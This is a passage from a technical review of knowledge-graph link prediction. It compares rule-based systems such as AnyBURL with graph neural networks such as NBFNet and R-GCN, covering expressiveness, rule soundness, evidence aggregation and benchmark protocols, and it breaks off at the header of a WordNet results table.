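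Unlike AnyBURL, NBFNet has no direct way to represent a rule about a specific entity, such as "people who live in London speak English". The rule needs a label for London, but NBFNet labels only the query entity, so it could identify London only from the pattern of facts around it.

### A rule that NBFNet cannot represent

Some rules require two pieces of evidence to come from the same entity. Suppose people tend to be citizens of a country where one of their colleagues was both born and educated:

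citizenOf(X, Y) ← colleague(X, A), bornIn(A, B), cityOf(B, Y), studiedAt(A, C), universityIn(C, Y)

Ana has two colleagues, Bea and Carl. Here are two possible graphs.

| | Bea born in | Bea studied in | Carl born in | Carl studied in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph 1 | Portugal | Portugal | France | France |
| Graph 2 | Portugal | France | France | Portugal |

The rule predicts Portugal in graph 1, because of Bea, but not in graph 2. If the two graphs are otherwise alike, NBFNet gives Portugal the same score in both. In each graph, Portugal receives one message that started with a colleague's birthplace and another that started with a colleague's university, and neither message identifies the colleague.

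Qiu and colleagues call this structure U and prove that no network of this type can represent it. NBFNet can represent a looser structure, T, which requires a colleague born in the country and a colleague educated there but allows them to be different people. T holds for Portugal in both graphs.

*A Theory of Link Prediction via Relational Weisfeiler-Leman on Knowledge Graphs* (Huang, Ceylan and colleagues, 2023) found the same boundary by a different method. The Weisfeiler-Leman test is a standard procedure for telling graphs apart by colouring their nodes. The paper's relational version starts by giving the query entity one colour and every other entity another. Each round then recolours the entities, and two entities keep the same colour only if the colours of the entities that link to them and the relations on those links also match.

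Huang and colleagues proved that if two candidates have the same colour after a given number of rounds, no NBFNet-type network can score them differently after that many rounds. They also proved that some network of this type separates every pair of candidates that the test separates. In the example, Bea and Carl have the same colour in every round, and so do their two birthplaces, their two universities and the two countries. The colours also match between the two graphs. Adding a reversed copy of every fact makes the test stronger in general, but it doesn't help here.

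R-GCN and CompGCN can represent much less, because they compute entity vectors without marking the query entity. If Ana was born in a Portuguese city and Eva in an Italian one, and their surroundings in the graph otherwise look alike, the two women get the same vector, so the network must give Portugal the same score for both. Qiu and colleagues proved that CompGCN can represent only rules that describe the two ends of a link separately, such as "both things are red". Their proof assumes that entities have no individual starting vectors. In the transductive setting, R-GCN usually learns such vectors and can use them to tell Ana from Eva, but it then relies on what it has stored about the two women rather than on a general rule.

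Huang and colleagues also tested which part of NBFNet's design matters. They built networks that mark the query entity as NBFNet does but form messages as R-GCN does. On four inductive versions of FB15k-237, with the right answer ranked against 50 random alternatives, one such network had a Hits@10 between 0.850 and 0.941. The same network with NBFNet's main message function scored between 0.784 and 0.940. Marking the query entity therefore seems to matter more than how messages are formed. This is a good explanation of why path-based networks outperform R-GCN, but it doesn't show that they do so by using rules, because marking the query entity also makes every other pattern in the language available.

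### Does training find the rules?

Qiu and colleagues generated six small graphs, each built around a single rule. They added random facts so that a cruder version of the rule would fail, then added the conclusion wherever the full rule applied. The table gives results for three of the rules, as the percentage of test queries each network answered correctly.

| Rule | R-GCN | NBFNet | NBFNet with extra labels |
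|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of three facts | 1.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Two chains that may be separate (T) | 6.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Two chains through the same entity (U) | 1.4 | 54.1 | 83.8 |

NBFNet also scored 100% on the other three, a chain of four facts and two chains with side conditions. Some of the test sets were tiny (the one for T had only 15 facts), but the one for the chain of three had 254. This is good evidence that a network can learn a general rule through ordinary training.

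A network can be fairly accurate without learning the rule behind the queries. NBFNet cannot represent rule U but still answered more than half the queries for it correctly, presumably by using a looser rule such as T. The version with extra labels can represent U but still got 16% wrong, so a network can fail to learn a rule that it is able to represent.

These graphs were also complete, unlike real ones. When Qiu and colleagues deleted 20% of the facts, accuracy on the three-fact chain fell to 52%. We should expect about that from a system that depends on the whole chain, since all three facts survive with a probability of 0.8³, or 51%. On an incomplete benchmark, a network that used only complete chains would miss many answers, so training favours using any other evidence that helps.

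To handle U, Qiu and colleagues added the extra labels, which are distinct starting vectors for individual entities. Once Bea has a label, the network can check that the person born in Portugal and the person who studied there are both Bea. However, the network may also learn a rule about Bea that doesn't apply to anyone else's colleagues. Qiu and colleagues therefore labelled only entities whose number of outgoing links exceeded a threshold, which was 300 on FB15k-237.

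Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Logical Expressiveness in Graph Neural Networks via Path-Neighbor Aggregation*, showed this weakness by building a version of the U data in which the labels at test time differed from those in training. The labelled network scored 59.5%, barely better than plain NBFNet at 56.8%. Such labels also can't be used on a graph whose entities are all new. Their alternative, PN-GNN, runs NBFNet as usual, then adds a summary of the entities on the paths between the query entity and each candidate to that candidate's vector. It needs no labels and scored 68.9% on the altered data.

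Both remedies make little difference on the main benchmarks. On FB15k-237, Yu and colleagues report an MRR of 0.415 for NBFNet, 0.421 with labels and 0.423 for PN-GNN. On WN18RR, the figures are 0.551, 0.555 and 0.555. Rules like U occur in real data, and Qiu and colleagues give an example from a dataset of family relations. Either such rules matter little on these two benchmarks or the improved networks mostly fail to learn them.

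### What makes a rule sound for a network

Researchers don't know which rules to look for on a real graph, as they did on the generated graphs, and a list of rules extracted from a network may misdescribe the network. For example, NeuralLP and DRUM can output the weighted rules they have learned, but those rules can derive facts that the model doesn't predict and miss facts that it does.

*Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) defines a rule as sound for a network if, on every possible graph, the network predicts every fact that the rule derives. This strict criterion requires yes-or-no predictions, so the network accepts a fact when its score reaches a threshold. A rule that is false in the world can still be sound for a network if the network consistently makes the corresponding mistake.

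For some networks, testing a few small graphs is enough to tell whether a rule is sound for all graphs. To test the citizenship rule, we build a graph with just the facts bornIn(a, b) and cityOf(b, c) and check whether the network predicts citizenOf(a, c). We repeat the test for cases where some variables stand for the same entity. If the network fails any of these tests, the rule is unsound.

Passing all the tests on the small graphs proves that the rule is sound only if the network is monotonic, meaning that adding a fact to the graph never removes a prediction. Any graph to which the rule applies contains a copy of one of the small graphs, so a monotonic network that makes the prediction on the small graph also makes it on the larger one. In a non-monotonic network, an additional fact about a, b or c might remove the prediction.

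### The search for sound rules in R-GCN

Morris and colleagues tested a two-layer R-GCN that adds up the messages from an entity's neighbours. To predict links, they gave the network a node for each pair of entities that already share a fact, with one output number per relation. This differs from the standard ranking task, because the network can't predict a link between two entities that share no fact.

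They then examined the weights behind each output number. If all the weights are zero or positive, adding facts can never lower the number, so the small-graph test works for rules about that relation. They also identified less obvious combinations of weights for which the test works. At the other extreme, adding the right facts can always push some outputs, which they call unbounded, below the threshold.

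If an output is unbounded, no rule that predicts the corresponding relation can be sound. As a simplified example, suppose a rule's conditions put the score 5 points above the threshold, and each extra entity of a certain kind, attached in a certain way, contributes −0.01. Adding 501 such entities removes the prediction, even though the rule's conditions still hold. The same construction works however much the conditions contribute. To find unbounded outputs, Morris and colleagues sampled 1,000 combinations of entity type and connecting relations and checked whether the resulting contribution was negative.

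The experiments used three small inductive benchmarks, taken from WordNet, Freebase and NELL (a knowledge graph extracted from the web), and several datasets made with LogInfer. LogInfer applies chosen rules to an existing graph and adds the conclusions, so researchers know which rules a model should learn. Most of these rules were very simple, such as "R(x, y) implies S(x, y)" or "R(x, y) implies R(y, x)". Some datasets also included rules with an exception, of the form "R(x, y) implies T(x, y) unless y has an S link".

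The standard R-GCN had no sound rules on any dataset, because every output was unbounded. Morris and colleagues then trained a monotonic version by setting any negative weight to zero after each training step. The table compares the two versions' accuracy (in percent) at telling true facts from false ones. The last column shows how many of the injected rules without exceptions were sound for the monotonic version.

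| Dataset | Standard R-GCN | Monotonic version | Injected rules that were sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet, simple implications | 98.9 | 98.8 | 100 |
| WordNet, many more conclusions added | 99.7 | 99.7 | 98 |
| Freebase, simple implications | 92.2 | 97.5 | 54 |
| WordNet, implications with and without exceptions | 89.0 | 66.9 | 52 |
| WordNet benchmark | 94.0 | 95.2 | – |
| NELL benchmark | 60.4 | 91.9 | – |
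| Freebase benchmark | 68.4 | 75.0 | – |

The most striking result is in the second row, where the standard R-GCN got 99.7% of the test facts right without a single sound rule, even though the dataset was meant to make the rules as easy as possible to learn. The monotonic version was just as accurate and made nearly all the injected rules sound. So the data and the basic design both allowed sound rules, but ordinary training didn't produce them. The standard R-GCN fit the training data more closely than the monotonic version on all the datasets with only simple implications, which suggests that its negative weights mostly helped it fit details.

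The fourth row shows how the restriction reduces performance when the true rules have exceptions. A monotonic network can't represent "unless", because a new fact that creates an exception should remove a prediction, and new facts never remove predictions in a monotonic network. A compromise that sets only the smallest weights to zero gave intermediate results. When Morris and colleagues required at least half of the outputs to be monotonic, accuracy was 69.6% and 30% of the injected rules without exceptions were sound.

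A badly chosen threshold could account for much of the large gain on NELL. Few pairs in the validation set shared a fact in the input, so there was little data for choosing the threshold, and the standard R-GCN accepted only 22% of the true test facts.

### Soundness can come cheaply or at a high price

Most systems built on R-GCN apply a scoring function to the vectors of two entities instead of using nodes for pairs, which lets them score any pair. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) extended the method to these systems. Some scoring functions, such as RESCAL and DistMult, become monotonic when their weights can't be negative, but others, including ComplEx and RotatE, can't be made monotonic this way because they involve subtraction.

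On data with injected rules, the monotonic systems were usually about five percentage points less accurate, and around half of the injected rules were sound. With RESCAL, for example, accuracy on WordNet with simple implications fell from 92.7% to 88.6%, and 60% of the injected rules were sound. On the real benchmarks, accuracy often rose, including from 58.8% to 91.0% on the Freebase benchmark.

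Accuracy depends on the threshold, but link prediction normally uses a ranking. The area under the precision-recall curve doesn't depend on a single threshold and is high when true facts score above false ones. On the validation data for the same Freebase benchmark, it fell from 0.96 to 0.61 with the restriction. Morris and colleagues suggest that the unrestricted systems overfit the validation facts. Alternatively, the restriction may have improved the yes-or-no decisions but worsened the ordering, in which case it would hurt performance on a ranking benchmark more than the accuracy figures imply.

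A large number of sound rules doesn't show that a network is good either, because every rule is sound for a network that predicts everything. With a scoring function called NAM, an average of 970 of the 980 possible one-condition rules on the NELL benchmark were sound, but the system accepted every true fact in the test set and nearly all the false ones.

A theorem in the same paper exposes a deeper problem with chains. It concerns monotonic networks that encode entities first and take the maximum of their neighbours' messages. If the citizenship rule is sound for such a network, a looser rule that no longer connects the two ends must be sound as well, such as

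citizenOf(X, Y) ← bornIn(X, A), cityOf(B, Y)

This rule makes everyone with a recorded birthplace a citizen of every country with a recorded city. The network computes the two entities' vectors separately, so it can't detect that Ana's birthplace and Portugal's city are the same place. A network of this kind that follows a chain rule without exception will therefore also predict links between many pairs of entities that the chain doesn't connect.

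R-GCN, as originally described, averages the messages from neighbours instead of adding them. Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, showed that averaging breaks monotonicity even if no weight is negative. If an entity's only neighbour has a certain property, the average for that property is 1. Adding 99 neighbours without it lowers the average to 0.01. A rule that relies on a neighbour's property can therefore be sound only if the network would reach the same conclusion without the property.

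They used the same nodes for pairs as the 2024 study and proved that every sound rule in a broad class without exceptions reduces to rules about a single pair of entities in a fixed order, such as "R(x, y) and S(x, y) imply T(x, y)". This excludes even "R(x, y) implies R(y, x)", which reverses the pair. On WordNet data with injected rules of that reversed form, a network with non-negative weights reached 100% accuracy but had an average of only 0.4 sound rules per training run. The network presumably used the reversed fact as evidence, but enough other neighbours could have diluted that evidence.

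Accuracy on the three real benchmarks rose when Morris and Horrocks ruled out negative weights, as it had for R-GCN with sums. On WordNet data that included rules with exceptions, it fell from 86.2% to 71.6%. There were no sound rules on the WordNet benchmark, one on the NELL benchmark, and 165 on the Freebase benchmark, of which 136 had one condition and 29 had none. On a separate dataset about universities, where the task was to classify entities, one sound rule was that everything is a publication. Publications have no incoming links in that dataset, so the network had no other way to recognise them. The rule is absurd, but it accurately describes the network, and the test accuracy of 91.5% did not reveal it.

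### What a falling score reveals

None of these three studies tested NBFNet or A\*Net, so we can't assume that those networks have no sound rules. Monotonicity suggests a simpler experiment for any network that takes the graph as input when it makes a prediction. We add a fact and see whether a candidate's score goes down.

Adding a fact never removes a conclusion drawn from a fixed set of positive rules, such as AnyBURL's. AnyBURL's scores can't fall either if the confidences stay fixed and it combines them by maximum or noisy-or. In the earlier example, Portugal had a noisy-or score of 0.9 from the birthplace and spouse rules, and no new fact about Ana could reduce it. Portugal's rank could still fall, because the new fact might raise France's score, so the experiment has to measure scores rather than ranks.

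Positive rules combined in this way cannot describe a network whose score for a candidate falls when a fact is added. Betz, Stelzner and colleagues found such falls with NBFNet and A\*Net. A logistic regression over AnyBURL's rules could show a similar fall if some of its weights were negative.

A score that falls when facts are added can be correct, because some rules have exceptions. On data with such rules, the standard R-GCN beat its monotonic version by 22 percentage points because it could withdraw a conclusion. But averaging can also dilute good evidence in any network that uses it, so a fall does not prove that training found a meaningful negative pattern. To find out which explanation is right, researchers have to vary the kind of fact they add and compare the effects.

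### Is soundness too strict a standard?

Evidence in a knowledge graph is usually uncertain, so a predictor should be able to change its answer. If the birthplace rule has a confidence of 0.8, one in five of its predictions is missing from the graph. A predictor that drops the rule's conclusion when other facts strongly support a different answer may be more accurate than one that never does, but the rule is then unsound for that predictor. Even AnyBURL's own rules are not all sound for it. If AnyBURL scores each answer by the highest confidence among the rules that predict it, and accepts scores of at least 0.7, then the spouse rule, with a confidence of 0.5, is unsound because it isn't enough for a prediction on its own.

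The counterexamples may also be unrealistic. Morris and colleagues' proof adds as many new entities as it takes to cancel the rule's evidence, with no upper limit. A network might follow a rule on every graph anyone is likely to build and fail only when some entity has a million neighbours of one type.

This reply is persuasive for rules mined from real data, but less so for the injected ones. The injected rule "R(x, y) implies S(x, y)" had no exceptions, so its definition gave no reason for doubt, yet R-GCN still learned weights that let other facts override it. We don't know how often that would happen on realistic graphs. Morris and colleagues leave relaxed definitions of soundness to future work. One option would be to take the cases in a real graph where a rule applies, add plausible facts nearby, and count how often the network keeps the conclusion. A high share would be good evidence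 that it has learned the rule in the everyday sense, even if the rule is not strictly sound.

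## How much of the networks' lead comes from ranking and combining evidence?

A rule system's ranking depends on its rules, how it combines rules that propose the same candidate, and how it orders candidates that no rule proposes. Researchers have changed the combining and ordering steps in AnyBURL to see how much of the networks' lead they explain. Better ways of combining rules close about 40% of the gap in MRR on FB15k-237, but most of the gap on WN18RR remains.

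### Better ways of combining rules

Betz compared several ways of scoring answers with AnyBURL's rules. The table shows each method's MRR alongside those of the two path-based networks. The standard method ranks each answer by its most confident rule and uses further rules only to break ties.

| Scoring method | FB15k-237 | WN18RR |
|---|---|---|
| AnyBURL, standard method | 0.331 | 0.497 |
| AnyBURL, noisy-or over the five most confident rules | 0.347 | 0.499 |
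| AnyBURL, logistic regression | 0.365 | 0.500 |
| AnyBURL, best of three learned methods for each relation | 0.368 | 0.503 |
| A\*Net | 0.411 | 0.549 |
| NBFNet | 0.415 | 0.551 |

NBFNet's MRR is higher than the standard method's by 0.084 on FB15k-237 and 0.054 on WN18RR. Logistic regression reduces the lead to 0.050 and 0.051, respectively. The logistic regression in the table has no negative weights. Allowing them made no difference on WN18RR and slightly lowered the MRR on FB15k-237, to 0.362.

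Learning helps because AnyBURL estimates each rule's confidence separately. Betz gives an example of two rules that predict a person's employer, one from the person's field of expertise and the other from the field they graduated in. Suppose the graph lists the same people under both relations, and each rule has a confidence of 0.5. Noisy-or gives their shared predictions a score of 0.75, although the second rule adds no information. Fitting the confidences together can lower each to about 0.29, which brings the combined score back to 0.5. When Betz refitted the confidences this way and kept the noisy-or formula, MRR rose from 0.333 to 0.357 on FB15k-237. On WN18RR it rose from 0.446 to 0.496, which only matches the standard method.

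Rules can also provide stronger evidence together than noisy-or allows. *RulE* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two weak rules for "X is Y's mother". One requires only that X is a parent of Y, so X could be the father. The other requires only that X is a sister of Y's aunt, so X could be another aunt. If both apply, X is almost certainly the mother.

To capture such combinations, their system, also called RulE, multiplies each rule's confidence by the number of paths that satisfy the rule and feeds the results into a small neural network. Using rules alone, it had an MRR of 0.335 on FB15k-237 and 0.514 on WN18RR. Replacing the neural network with a simple sum lowered these figures to 0.276 and 0.390, and replacing it with a maximum lowered them to 0.256 and 0.294. These drops probably overstate the value of learned aggregation, since AnyBURL scores 0.331 and 0.497 with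 little more than a maximum. RulE's confidences may be poorly suited to simple formulas because they come from learned vectors, not from the share of each rule's predictions that are correct.

Betz also tried a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It took as input a learned vector for every rule that proposed a candidate. It reached 0.507 on WN18RR but only 0.335 on FB15k-237. Choosing between the transformer and a simpler model for each relation raised the WN18RR figure to 0.511. Betz could not determine what the transformer had learned, but noticed that some sets of rules produced strongly negative scores.

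AnyBURL might also trail the networks because it applies each rule only once. To test this, Betz took the 10% of rules with the highest confidence for each relation, added their conclusions to the FB15k-237 graph, then applied all the rules to the larger graph. The MRR fell from 0.331 to 0.300, and a second round lowered it to 0.283. This crude form of chaining treats every conclusion as a fact, so mistakes accumulate. A method that tracked the uncertainty of each conclusion might do better.

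All these methods can rank only the candidates that rules propose. In Betz's tests, the right answer was missing from AnyBURL's top 100 for 25% of queries on FB15k-237 and 30% on WN18RR, and those queries added nothing to the MRR. If AnyBURL had proposed 100 other candidates, the loss would be tiny, because an answer in 101st place has a reciprocal rank below 0.01. But AnyBURL often proposes far fewer, and ranking the remaining entities sensibly could then put the right answer near the top.

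### An experiment that separates the two steps

In *Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion with GNNs and Rules*, Anil, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2023) proposed that AnyBURL does worse than NBFNet because it does not rank candidates that no rule reaches and relies on the single best rule for each of the rest. They measured how much AnyBURL loses at each step.

For the query citizenOf(ana, ?) in the earlier example, rules reach Portugal and France, while Spain, Italy and every other entity get a score of zero. Anil and colleagues' baseline ranks the zero-score candidates in random order below Portugal and France. Their first change keeps AnyBURL's order for Portugal and France but uses NBFNet to rank the rest.

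The other change re-scores the reached candidates. For each candidate, the program collects up to five of the most confident rule instances (rules applied to particular entities), or more if there are ties. Each instance is a path from the query entity to the candidate, and the paths together form a small graph. CompGCN, an older message-passing network, then scores this graph. It can learn to give more weight to several independent paths than to several that share the same fact. Because the graph contains only the facts used by a few rules, a person can still inspect the evidence behind each score.

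The tests used twelve small inductive datasets, four each from FB15k-237, WN18RR and NELL-995 (a subset of the NELL graph). AnyBURL ran for ten seconds to learn rules with up to four conditions. The rules contained only variables, so they could apply to new entities. The table gives the MRR for six of the datasets, with every entity in the target graph as a candidate. The last column shows a further hybrid, in which NBFNet orders the candidates within the reached and unreached groups, but every reached candidate still ranks above every unreached one.

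| Dataset | AnyBURL | NBFNet ranks unreached candidates | CompGCN ranks reached candidates | Both changes | NBFNet alone | NBFNet ranks both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 v1 | 0.355 | 0.429 | 0.370 | 0.444 | 0.454 | 0.468 |
| FB15k-237 v3 | 0.338 | 0.365 | 0.407 | 0.433 | 0.475 | 0.492 |
| WN18RR v1 | 0.391 | 0.395 | 0.681 | 0.685 | 0.702 | 0.725 |
| WN18RR v4 | 0.550 | 0.553 | 0.603 | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.632 |
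| NELL-995 v3 | 0.391 | 0.455 | 0.347 | 0.412 | 0.452 | 0.483 |
| NELL-995 v4 | 0.332 | 0.384 | 0.333 | 0.385 | 0.345 | 0.399 |

### The cause differs between datasets

On FB15k-237 v1, the two changes together close 90% of the gap, and most of the gain comes from ranking unreached candidates. AnyBURL put the right answer in the top ten for 44% of queries, and letting NBFNet rank the unreached candidates raised this to 59%.

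On WN18RR v1, nearly all the gain comes from combining rules. AnyBURL ranked the right answer in the top ten for 76% of queries but first for only 23%. CompGCN ranked it first for 62%. Anil and colleagues explain that individual rules are weak evidence on these WordNet graphs, so the number of rules that predict the same answer matters. Even combining rules with plain noisy-or raised the MRR from 0.391 to 0.573.

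On the full WN18RR benchmark, by contrast, noisy-or does worse than the standard method and learned aggregation barely helps. AnyBURL already does much better there, ranking the right answer first for 46% of queries. It also had an hour to learn rules instead of ten seconds, and could use rules that name particular entities. Poor aggregation therefore explains most of the gap on some small WordNet graphs but little of it on the full benchmark used for the headline comparison.

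With both changes, NBFNet still leads by 0.042 on FB15k-237 v3, almost a third of its original lead, and by 0.036 on v4. AnyBURL's low starting score on these datasets also depends on which rules it may use. Meilicke, Gemulla and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Baseline for Inductive Knowledge Base Completion*, obtained an MRR of 0.490 on v3 by restricting AnyBURL to simple frequency rules taken from the target graph.

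On NELL-995, combining more evidence can make the ranking worse. A program extracted this graph from text, and many of the rules that AnyBURL learns from it are nonsense. For example, one path gives reasonable support for tigers being wild animals, since they have something in common with elephants, which are wild animals. Most of the other paths are irrelevant, such as one based on wild animals preying on tigers. Relying on the best rule avoids some of this noise. On v3, CompGCN lowered the MRR from 0.391 to 0.347. Keeping AnyBURL's order and using NBFNet to rank the unreached candidates raised it from 0.391 to 0.455, slightly above NBFNet alone.

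The amount of data for each relation matters too. CompGCN generally helped most with frequent relations, which had many training examples. AnyBURL had found few rules for rare relations, and ranking the unreached candidates helped most with those.

### What the two changes leave unexplained

Anil and colleagues conclude that the two weaknesses are mostly responsible for AnyBURL's lower scores. The results support this as an account of where in the ranking AnyBURL loses, but they are weaker evidence of what information it lacks. NBFNet uses everything it has learned to rank the unreached candidates. It may rank some higher because they are popular or of a plausible type, and it may also use good rules that AnyBURL missed in its ten seconds. Ranking the unreached candidates by popularity alone would help separate these explanations.

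CompGCN may also do more than add up evidence for a candidate. A path that ends at a candidate shows one of that candidate's existing links, and the network could learn to lower the scores of candidates that have certain links. Some of the gain from "combining rules" could then come from these negative patterns.

Comparing the last hybrid with the one that makes both changes is more informative. In both, AnyBURL divides the candidates into the same two groups and NBFNet ranks the unreached ones. They differ only in that CompGCN orders the reached candidates from a handful of rule instances, while NBFNet uses the whole graph. NBFNet did better on all twelve datasets, by 0.014 to 0.075 (0.059 on FB15k-237 v3). So even among candidates that rules already propose, NBFNet gains from something that CompGCN does not extract from the best few rule instances. This could be additional rules, longer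 paths or facts about the candidates themselves.

### Does the last hybrid expose spurious correlations?

The last hybrid also had a higher MRR than NBFNet alone on all twelve datasets, by 0.014 to 0.064. Anil and colleagues take this as a sign that NBFNet tends to learn spurious correlations (patterns in the training data that do not hold in general) and that rules can correct for them.

This hybrid uses AnyBURL only as a filter, which moves candidates that no rule proposes below every candidate that a rule proposes. Suppose NBFNet ranks Brazil first and Portugal second for Ana's citizenship, and a rule proposes Portugal but none proposes Brazil. The filter moves Portugal to first place. If Portugal is the correct answer, its reciprocal rank rises from 0.5 to 1, but if Brazil is correct, its rank falls. The filter can therefore raise the correct answer only if a rule proposes it, and otherwise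 can only lower it. The hybrid's higher MRR means that the rises outweighed the falls on that measure, but Hits@10 on WN18RR v1 fell from 0.832 to 0.822.

NBFNet must therefore have ranked some wrong, unreached candidates too high, but we can't tell why from this result. A spurious correlation is one possible reason. Another is random error, which combining different systems often reduces. Meilicke, Betz and Stuckenschmidt (2021), in *Why a Naive Way to Combine Symbolic and Latent Knowledge Base Completion*, combined rules with embedding models after training and improved the results for every model and dataset they tried. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, a simple combination of this kind beat both the embedding model RotatE and a rule-only system on five of six datasets, but did worse than RotatE on the sixth, YAGO3-10.

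Betz used a similar filter with embedding models: rules chose up to 100 candidates, and an embedding model ranked them. MRR rose for every model on all four benchmarks. Such a filter can remove implausible answers. For example, when the task was to predict which festival had shown the film *Metropolis*, ComplEx ranked the correct festival 25th, just below the USA and death from natural causes. Betz suggests that ComplEx had too few facts about the sensible candidates, so the random initial values of its vectors still influenced the ranking.

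If such errors are random, averaging several training runs should remove some of them without any rules. Betz trained ComplEx five times on WN18RR. The individual runs had MRRs between 0.474 and 0.476, and averaging their predictions raised the MRR to 0.486, close to the 0.490 that the rule filter achieved. For DistMult, another embedding model, no single run exceeded 0.454, averaging gave 0.459, and the filter gave 0.479. Random error can explain most of the filter's benefit for ComplEx but much less of it for DistMult.

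These results do not settle the question, because NBFNet has no entity vectors and so its random errors may be smaller. Anil and colleagues point out that the filter helped most on NELL-995, where noise makes spurious correlations more likely. The average gain there was 0.047, compared with about 0.02 on the Freebase datasets and 0.025 on the WordNet ones. But noisy data would also increase random error. A better test would average several runs of NBFNet and then apply the filter. If the filter still helped, and the same wrong candidates had ranked too high in every run, the case for a learned pattern would be much stronger. Researchers could then change facts around those candidates to identify the pattern.

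### The test set-up can change the diagnosis

Early studies of these inductive datasets ranked the right answer against only 50 randomly chosen entities, because their models were too slow to score every candidate. Anil and colleagues repeated their own experiments in this setting. On FB15k-237 v3, AnyBURL had a Hits@10 of 0.847 and NBFNet 0.946. Letting NBFNet rank the candidates that no rule had proposed raised AnyBURL to 0.952, so the way AnyBURL combines rules seemed not to matter. But with every entity as a candidate, the same hybrid reached only 0.538, against 0.653 for NBFNet. The sampled setting hides this difference because, with only 51 candidates, an answer that any rule proposes almost always reaches the top ten, however AnyBURL orders the proposed candidates.

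Anil and colleagues also found that studies had used the data in incompatible ways. In the original set-up, developers choose a model's settings using validation facts from the training graph, then test it on held-out facts from the target graph. NodePiece's developers chose settings using validation facts from the target graph, and CBGNN's developers used that graph's main set of facts. RED-GNN's developers tested their model on the target graph's validation and test facts together. The published scores are therefore not directly comparable, even when they are listed under the same dataset name.

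Ties are a particular problem for rule systems, because every candidate that no rule reaches gets the same score. Rossi, Firmani and colleagues point out in *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* that under the most lenient treatment of ties, a model that gave every entity the same score would get a perfect result. Anil and colleagues avoided this by shuffling the unreached candidates. An unusually high score for a rule system is a reason to check such details. For example, Tang and colleagues list an MRR of 0.67 on WN18RR for the rule learner NCRL, far above NBFNet's 0.551, but only 0.30 on FB15k-237. Someone should rerun both systems under the same protocol before we treat the WN18RR result as evidence that rules can beat the networks.

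### Datasets on which rules do as well

The networks do not lead on every dataset. Betz found no substantial advantage for NBFNet over the best rule-based method on YAGO3-10. Tang and colleagues compared NBFNet with the full version of RulE, which combines rules with embeddings. NBFNet did better on FB15k-237, WN18RR and UMLS, a small biomedical graph. RulE did better on Kinship, a graph of family ties among 104 people, with an MRR of 0.736 against NBFNet's 0.635. On another dataset of family relations, RulE scored 0.984, at least comparable to NBFNet.

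Tang and colleagues suggest that rules work better where more facts follow from other facts. As a rough measure, they used the share of facts that belong to a closed loop of at most three facts, since a rule's conditions and conclusion form such a loop. The share was 100% in Kinship and the family dataset, 88% in FB15k-237 and 45% in WN18RR. But it was also 100% in UMLS, where NBFNet did better.

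The Kinship result is also weaker evidence for rules than RulE's lead over NBFNet suggests. RulE scored 0.673 with rules alone, still above NBFNet, but RotatE scored 0.672 without using explicit rules. Kinship also has fewer training facts (3,206) than test facts (5,343), which is unusual, so NBFNet may have struggled with the small amount of training data rather than with Kinship's rules.

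## What did the networks learn on the WordNet benchmark that the rules missed?

On WN18RR, better ways of combining AnyBURL's rules left most of the networks' lead in place, so NBFNet and A\*Net probably use information that the rules lack. Betz and colleagues found that the networks use the fact that most words in WordNet have only one direct broader term. The networks give a low score to any answer that would give a word a second one.

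### A query with no evidence for the right answer

Betz and colleagues first studied this behaviour on a small invented graph, the zoo dataset. One hundred students walk through a zoo in a ring, and each follows exactly one other student. Each student also has a visits link to the zoo. The ring has one gap, and the facts around it are:

- follows(sandy, lisa)
- follows(lisa, bobby)
- follows(anna, mike)

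The missing fact is follows(bobby, anna), which serves as the test fact. The head query is follows(?, anna), or "who follows Anna?"

Anyone looking at a drawing of the ring would answer Bobby, because he fills the gap, but a rule that favours him is much harder to find. Bobby visits the zoo, as does everyone else. Lisa follows him, but every student except Anna has a follower. The only chain of follows facts between Bobby and Anna goes the long way round the ring and has 99 links, and NBFNet can cover only six.

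Bobby is the only student in the graph who doesn't already follow someone, and no student follows two people. A system can therefore rank Bobby first by lowering everyone else's score. Betz and colleagues describe a simple procedure that does this. It gives every student a random score between 0 and 1, then subtracts 2 from the score of each student who already follows someone. Bobby's score stays above 0, and all the others fall below −1.

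Betz and colleagues trained each system ten times. On the head query, AnyBURL's rules with logistic regression and ComplEx both had an average MRR of 0.02, about the same as ranking the candidates at random. NBFNet ranked Bobby first in every run, for an MRR of 1.00, and A\*Net scored 1.00 or 0.95 depending on a training setting. When the researchers made Bobby follow some other student and retrained the networks, their MRR fell sharply. This is strong evidence that the networks had relied on the missing link.

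The pattern behind this result is the only-one-tail rule. For a relation p, it states that

p(x, z) implies not p(x, y), for every y other than z.

The rule helps with head queries because some candidates already have a tail and others don't. In the tail query follows(bobby, ?), every candidate would be bobby's tail, so the rule cannot distinguish between them. The networks also did well on the zoo's tail query, but only because each student in the ring also has a single follower.

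### How a network detects the missing link

In the design by Zhu and colleagues, the messages for the query follows(?, anna) start from Anna. They reach Mike and the zoo in the first round, then spread from the zoo to all the students in the second. From the third round on, students also receive messages from their neighbours in the ring. Sandy follows Lisa, so she gets a message from Lisa along the reversed copy of follows(sandy, lisa), as well as one from the student behind her. Bobby gets a message from Lisa, who is behind him, but none from anyone in front. The network only has to learn that a message from the student in front should lower the score.

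The networks learn this from the same contrast as in the earlier citizenship example. When the program hides follows(lisa, bobby) to score it, Lisa appears to follow nobody, but when it scores the corrupted fact follows(sandy, bobby), the graph still shows that Sandy follows Lisa.

AnyBURL cannot reproduce this pattern, even with negative weights in the logistic regression. It would need the rule follows(X, anna) ← follows(X, A), which it never forms because no student follows both Anna and someone else. ComplEx's only information about Bobby is his stored vector. If anything, training ComplEx lowers Bobby's score as a follower, since he appears in that role only in corrupted facts.

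### Where the gap on WN18RR lies

In WordNet, hypernym(red, colour) means that "colour" is the direct broader term, or hypernym, of "red". WordNet's entries are sets of synonyms, called synsets, but this section calls them words for simplicity. Betz and colleagues retrained both networks and compared their MRR with the MRR of a logistic regression that combined AnyBURL's rules. This regression scored 0.504, slightly more than the 0.500 for the version in the previous section.

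| System | All queries | Tail queries | Head queries | Head queries for hypernym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
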